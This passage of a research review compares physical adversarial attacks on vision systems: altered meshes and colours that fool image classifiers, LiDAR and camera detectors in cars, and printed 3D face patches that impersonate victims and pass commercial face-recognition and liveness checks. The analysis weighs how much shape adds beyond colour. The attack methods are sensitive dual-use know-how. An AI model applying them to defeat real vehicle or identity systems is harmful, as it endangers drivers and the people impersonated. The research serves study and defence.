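Cao and colleagues suggest adding cameras and LiDARs at other positions on the car, so that one shape would have to fool sensors from several directions at once. They also mention radar but caution that an altered shape could affect its measurements too. By May 2021 they had warned 31 companies that develop or test self-driving vehicles. Nineteen replied, and most of those were still investigating whether the attack affected them.

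### Other ways of making an altered shape

Photographs of objects altered only in shape seem to be rare in this research. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* lists *MeshAdv* as a digital attack in its overview of earlier attacks. The physical attacks it lists for ordinary cameras change an object's colours, and the only printed adversarial shapes it lists target LiDAR. The overview is short and may omit other prints. Researchers are also less likely to publish a print that failed, so one published success doesn't show how often altered shapes still fool a model once printed.

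*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) turned altered point clouds into meshes, printed them, scanned the prints and gave the network under attack the scans rather than photographs. This tests whether the printer reproduces the shape well enough, but not whether a photograph preserves the shading.

Attacks on LiDAR alone show that large objects can be easier to make. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes an object that hides a car from LiDAR when placed on its roof. The mesh has only 162 vertices and can be up to 1.4 metres wide, so its triangles are initially about 20 centimetres across. Someone could probably build such a shape from flat panels without a printer. But triangles that large would provide very little detail for an attack that relies on shading.

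Tu and colleagues also altered ordinary roof cargo, moving each vertex by at most 3 centimetres. An unaltered couch hid the car from the detector in 23.3% of cases, and the altered couch did so in 68.6%. For a chair, the rate rose only from 14.1% to 23.3%. A physical test therefore needs an unaltered object as a control, since an ordinary object in an unusual place can cause some failures by itself. Tu and colleagues say an attacker could print their shapes, but they don't report printing any, and all their tests use simulated LiDAR points.

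Five years later, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ObjVanish*, still considered a human-sized print difficult and expensive. Their method first searches for a combination of a person, an object and a pose that a LiDAR detector misses. It then approximates the result with real objects from a set of 13, such as umbrellas and backpacks, which a person holds or carries. In outdoor tests with a real 128-beam LiDAR, six detectors missed people walking towards the sensor 81.6% to 90.6% of the time. Real objects are a close enough match because the attack works by changing the person's overall outline. They could not reproduce a camera attack that depends on tilting thousands of small triangles by a few degrees.

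## Attacks that change shape and colour together

Many later attacks change an object's colours as well as its shape. Suppose the attacker can repaint each triangle of the grey aeroplane and move its vertices. With the light at 45°, tilting a triangle by 5.7° darkens it by about 10%. Lowering its reflectance from 0.5 to 0.45 has the same effect, and the attacker could just as easily lower it to 0.05. Under a fixed light, paint can therefore imitate almost any shading that small displacements produce, and it can add much stronger contrasts and other hues.

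Paint can't move the object's outline, though, and it can't change the distances that LiDAR or a depth camera measures. Vertex displacements therefore probably add little to a painted attack on an ordinary camera, unless they are large enough to shift the outline by several pixels.

To measure how much shape contributes, researchers have to test four versions of the object: unaltered, altered only in shape, altered only in colour, and altered in both. The success rate of the combined attack doesn't show whether the change in shape had any effect, because the change in colour may account for all the successes.

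### TT3D: colour through a radiance field

Huang and colleagues designed their method, TT3D, to make a single object that many networks would give the same wrong label, even when it was viewed from any side or 3D-printed.

TT3D starts from photographs of an object taken from several sides, instead of a finished 3D model, and fits a neural radiance field (NeRF) to them. A NeRF is a function, learned by a neural network, that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the program samples points along the line of sight and blends their colours, giving the most weight to dense points that nothing hides. The program adjusts the function until the drawn pictures match the photographs.

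Huang and colleagues use a faster version that stores lists of numbers, called features, in two 3D grids, one for shape and one for colour. The colour at a point x is

c = M(G(x))

where G looks up the features at x in the colour grid and M is a small neural network that turns them into red, green and blue. An algorithm called marching cubes converts the density into a triangle mesh, and each vertex takes the colour that the formula gives at its position.

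The attack changes the numbers in the grid and the weights of M, then recomputes all the vertex colours rather than editing them directly. Since one weight of M affects colours all over the object, the changes tend to form patterns instead of separate specks at each vertex. Huang and colleagues argue that editing thousands of vertex colours one by one fits the attack too closely to a single network.

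They treat shape differently. When they tried to change it through the radiance field, the object deformed badly, and comparing it with the original would have meant running marching cubes again and again. They therefore move the vertices of the finished mesh, as *MeshAdv* does. The full objective is

E[L_f] + β(λ₁R_rgb + λ₂R_cd + λ₃R_lap + λ₄R_edge)

L_f is the cross-entropy for the target label, averaged over random viewpoints, poses, distances, contrasts and amounts of blur. R_rgb is the squared difference between pictures of the altered and original objects. The other three penalties are the Chamfer distance, Laplacian smoothing and edge length, with weights of 3,000, 0.001 and 0.01. These weights suggest that the Chamfer distance constrains the shape most, although the terms differ in scale before weighting.

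### The comparison with a strengthened *MeshAdv*

For the main test, Huang and colleagues took 100 objects from 30 categories, gave each a random target label, and rendered it from 100 random viewpoints. They made two adversarial versions of each object, one against ResNet-101 and one against DenseNet-121, and tested each version on ten other networks, including two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16. The last column is the unweighted average of the ten results.

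| Attack | Made against | Success on that network | Average on ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened *MeshAdv* | ResNet-101 | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| TT3D | ResNet-101 | 89.0% | 65.4% |
| Strengthened *MeshAdv* | DenseNet-121 | 99.1% | 2.2% |
| TT3D | DenseNet-121 | 96.7% | 51.1% |

The *MeshAdv* in this table is a stronger version of the shape attack that Xiao and colleagues tested. Huang and colleagues let it change vertex positions and vertex colours together, with no limit on the colours. Its poor transfer is therefore evidence against editing colours vertex by vertex, but does not show how well a mesh altered only in shape would transfer. Liu's altered shapes transferred far more often, but the test was easier because the new network was given exactly the same picture and any wrong label probably counted.

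The strengthened attack shows how much colour helps when the viewpoint changes. It reached its target in 99.9% of random views on the network it was made for. With shape alone, Xiao and colleagues reached 28% to 79%, and only within an arc of at most 60°.

TT3D's gains in transfer come largely from how it treats colour. When the attack changed only the small network M, it succeeded 40% of the time on ResNet-50, a network it had not used. Changing only the grid raised this to 65%, and changing both raised it to 79%. TT3D's objects also look less noisy than those of the strengthened *MeshAdv*, but the comparison is unfair to the older method because Huang and colleagues had removed its limit on colour.

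### What moving the vertices added to TT3D

Huang and colleagues then ran TT3D with the vertices fixed, so that only colour could change.

| Made against | What changes | Success on that network | Average on ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Colour | 91.6% | 61.1% |
| ResNet-101 | Colour and vertices | 89.0% | 65.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | Colour | 94.3% | 44.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Colour and vertices | 96.7% | 51.1% |

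Moving the vertices improved transfer by 4 to 6 percentage points on average. All twenty results on unfamiliar networks went up, mostly by less than 8 points. The largest gain, from 73.0% to 89.1%, was on DenseNet-121 with objects made against ResNet-101, and it accounts for more than a third of the average gain in that group.

The twenty gains are all in the same direction, but they are not independent because they come from the same 100 objects, and Huang and colleagues give no margins of error. The version with movable vertices can also change the picture in more ways. If its pictures differ more from the originals, the gain may come from the larger change rather than from anything special about shape. A fairer test would compare the two versions at the same amount of visible change.

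Huang and colleagues left out the results for moving vertices alone because, they explain, changing only the shape while keeping it natural hardly ever reaches an arbitrary target. This is compatible with the near-perfect rates in *MeshAdv*, because Xiao's attack had to work from only one viewpoint and had an adjustable smoothness penalty, while TT3D must produce the same label from every side under fixed penalties. The claim is plausible, given how quickly Xiao's success rates fell as the range of views widened. Without the results, though, readers can't tell whether shape alone reached 1% or 10%, or whether weaker penalties would have helped.

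### Other renderers, other tasks and printed objects

Huang and colleagues optimized their objects in Nvdiffrast and then rendered them in MeshLab and Blender. Their figures show a clear loss of performance, although they write that the drop was not significant.

| Made against | Tested on | Nvdiffrast | MeshLab | Blender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | The same network | 89.0% | 60.7% | 83.9% |
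| ResNet-101 | Ten others (average) | 65.4% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | The same network | 96.7% | 74.7% | 88.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ten others (average) | 51.1% | 39.2% | 35.3% |

On unfamiliar networks, the attack's success rate fell by between a quarter and a third in most cases. It still reached a chosen label more than a third of the time without access to the target's renderer or network, which is a strong result for the combined attack. Neither Liu's nor Xiao's group tested an attacker who lacked both.

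The objects also misled two systems that connect images with words. Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a written prompt, found the target label in 76.94% of pictures. BLIP, which writes captions, used the target word for 97 of 300 pictures (32.33%). Both tests used a plain white background, which made the attack easier.

For the physical test, the team printed 20 objects, ten made to fool each network, on a Stratasys J850, which reproduces colour as well as shape. They placed each object on a surface and filmed it for about 20 seconds with a smartphone, moving in a full circle round it but not capturing the underside. This gave 200 frames per object for each of three backgrounds. The table shows how often the network gave the attacker's label.

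| Background | Objects made against ResNet-101 | Objects made against DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 81.30% | 79.30% |
| Second | 76.45% | 83.25% |
| Third | 91.55% | 84.50% |

On average, these rates are only 6 to 14 points below the rendered ones. The prints also worked on the ten unfamiliar networks, but success rates ranged from about 21% to 90%. Huang and colleagues do not report photographs of unaltered prints. This omission matters less for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one, since a network would rarely mistake an unaltered printed loaf of bread for a stove.

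The printed objects have both shape and colour altered, and the team did not print versions with only one of them altered. The objects' success over a full circle of views is therefore no evidence that altered geometry survives printing and photography. The ablation on rendered images suggests that colour changes alone would have produced most of that success.

### AT3D: printed patches worn on the face

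Shape may matter more for faces, because the shape of the eyes, nose and cheeks helps distinguish one person from another. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) printed coloured 3D patches that an attacker wears to pass as someone else. They call the method AT3D. The patches cover the area around the eyes, the eyes and nose, or the lower face, as a respirator does.

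A face recognition network turns each picture x into a list of numbers f(x), and compares two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

J = f(x_a) · f(x_b) / (‖f(x_a)‖ ‖f(x_b)‖)

If J exceeds a threshold, the system treats the pictures as showing the same person. The attacker therefore changes the patch to raise J between their own picture and the victim's.

Yang and colleagues first optimized the position and colour of every vertex, following *MeshAdv*. The mesh for the eyes-and-nose patch had 35,709 vertices. The attack tended to find solutions that transferred poorly to other networks, and the surface developed self-intersections and flying vertices. Adding Chamfer, Laplacian and edge-length penalties improved the surface only slightly and did not improve transfer. For example, the eye patch's success rate against one commercial service was 28.00% without the penalties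 and 27.50% with them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mesh has too many vertices for such penalties to control.

They replaced the vertices with the settings of a 3D morphable model, a statistical description of how human faces vary:

S = S̄ + B_id α + B_exp β

T = T̄ + B_tex τ

S̄ and T̄ are the shape and colours of an average face. The columns of B_id, B_exp and B_tex are typical ways in which faces differ in identity, expression and colouring. The attacker chooses how much of each to add by setting the numbers in α, β and τ, which contain 80, 64 and 80 numbers respectively. The 144 numbers in α and β control the whole shape. A single vertex can no longer move far from its neighbours, because changing any of these numbers moves large parts of the face together, and moderate values produce a smooth surface that still looks like a face.

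The next table shows success rates for the eye patch on 400 pairs of people, with ArcFace as the network under attack. The third column gives the average success rate across three other networks.

| What the attack optimizes | ArcFace | Other networks | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vertex's position and colour | 63.3% | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Face model, shape only | 77.8% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
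| Face model, colour only | 86.5% | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| Face model, both | 96.5% | 65.4% | 53.8% |

Here, changing shape alone was about as effective as changing colour alone on unfamiliar networks, and more effective against the commercial service. Changing both raised success against that service by 12 points over changing colour alone.

These figures probably overstate what optimizing the shape achieves. In the published procedure, the patch starts with the victim's shape and colours, adjusted to the attacker's pose. If the ablation used the same start, the "shape only" patch also had the victim's colours and the "colour only" patch the victim's shape. The table has no row for the starting patch, so how much each kind of optimization added is unknown.

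A test of different starting points offers better evidence that shape matters. Yang and colleagues gave the eyes-and-nose patch random colours and either the attacker's own face shape or the victim's, then optimized shape and colour as usual. The attack succeeded against the commercial service 42.25% of the time with the attacker's shape and 80.50% with the victim's. Starting with the victim's colours as well raised the rate only to 84.75%. But this result concerns a recognizable likeness of another person's face, which is closer to a disguise than to small displacements that leave an aeroplane looking the same.

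In physical tests, the team photographed volunteers under natural light, printed resin patches for 50 attacker-victim pairs, and stuck them to the attackers' faces. The average similarity to the victim rose from 22% to 82% on one commercial recognition service, from 9% to 84% on a second, and from 24% to 75% on a third. Each of four commercial checks meant to reject masks and photographs accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50 patches.

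They then tested two phones and two door-entry systems. All four had depth cameras, and the door-entry systems also had infrared cameras. On one device, 33 of the 50 attackers matched the victim, and 23 of them also passed the check for a real face. On the other three devices, 6, 7 and 3 out of 10 attackers succeeded.

The physical tests did not separate the effects of shape and colour. Relief probably helped with the depth cameras, which register a picture of a nose as flat. But any well-fitting printed mask has that advantage, whether or not an optimizer chose its exact shape.

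### Objects on or beside a car

Researchers have also attacked driving systems with objects that hide a nearby vehicle, and two groups report all four versions of the object. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) placed an object on the roofs of cars in recorded KITTI scenes. It began as a grey sphere 80 centimetres across with 162 vertices. The attack changed the positions and colours of the vertices to find one object that would work on every car.

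The attack targeted two detectors. In Frustum-PointNet, a camera network finds the car in the image, and a second network fits a 3D box to the LiDAR points in that region. EPNet combines camera and LiDAR features throughout. The next table shows how many of the originally detected cars each detector lost after the object was added. A car counts as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than 70%, so a badly placed box also counts as a loss.

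| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet | EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.39% | 5.45% |
| Altered shape | 34.24% | 5.91% |
| Altered colours | 42.80% | 48.64% |
| Both | 55.60% | 63.19% |

On EPNet, altering the shape alone raised the loss by less than half a percentage point over the plain sphere, while colour raised it by 43 points. On Frustum-PointNet, the altered shape was 10 points more effective than the sphere. That gain came entirely through LiDAR, because the researchers optimized the shape against the LiDAR network only and did not draw the object into the camera image in this test. The result therefore doesn't show that the shape could fool a camera.

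The combined attack beat colour alone by 13 points on Frustum-PointNet and 15 on EPNet, but both gains have simpler explanations than shape adding to the effect of colour. The colour-only test on Frustum-PointNet left the object out of the LiDAR data, and adding even a plain sphere there might have produced much of the difference. On EPNet, the altered mesh could grow to 120 by 120 by 80 centimetres, while the painted sphere stayed 80 centimetres across. Seen from behind, a shape that filled those limits would cover 1.9 times as much of the image as the sphere, with that much more room for paint. Abdelfattah and colleagues did not test a plain object of the larger size.

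An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Towards Universal Physical Attacks On Cascaded Camera-Lidar 3D Object Detection Models* (2021), reported that the altered shape cut Frustum-PointNet's average precision on easily visible cars from 85.66% to 37.36%. The later paper reports the same 37.36% with the altered shape, against 91.17% with no object, but adds that the plain grey sphere, used as a control, lowers precision to 52.81%. About 70% of the altered shape's apparent effect would therefore have come from putting a sphere of any kind on the roof.

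Tu and colleagues published a related attack in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021). According to Abdelfattah and colleagues, it used a single 3D object to attack a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data and is not publicly available. Hull and colleagues list it among attacks on geometry and describe the result as a textured mesh. Neither description gives a success rate for the shape alone, so they don't show how much the geometry contributed.

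*SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurement for cameras. It attacks detectors that combine images from six cameras into a top-down map of the surroundings, without LiDAR. The adversarial object stands on the ground near a vehicle, so the attacker never has to touch the car. It starts as a grey cylinder 2 metres tall and 60 centimetres wide, with 1,642 vertices, each of which may move up to 10 centimetres.

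The table gives the mean average precision of one such detector, BEVDet, on nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings. Lower values mean a more effective attack.

| Object beside the vehicles | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Plain grey cylinder | 26.3% |
| Altered shape | 25.2% |
| Altered colours | 13.6% |
| Both | 13.0% |

Compared with the plain cylinder, changing only the shape lowered precision by 1.1 points, and changing only the colours lowered it by 12.7. Changing the shape as well as the colours lowered it by only another 0.6 points. Li and colleagues note that this agrees with what Huang and colleagues observed about geometry.

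The object's small size in the image may explain much of this. BEVDet receives images 704 pixels wide. If each camera covers about 70°, the cylinder is only about 15 pixels wide at a distance of 20 metres, and its triangles, roughly 5 centimetres across, are little more than a pixel each. At that scale, fine shading would disappear and even a 10-centimetre displacement would move the outline by only 2 or 3 pixels, but broad patches of strong colour would remain visible. The deformed cars that Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested were just as small in the image, but their vertices could move by up to 72 centimetres, enough to change the outline substantially.

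For their physical test, Li and colleagues fixed the cylinder's shape and optimized only its colours, to make it easier to build. With the printed cylinder next to a real car, BEVDet misplaced the car's bounding box or reported cars that did not exist. The test therefore demonstrates an attack through colour alone, even though the object is a mesh.
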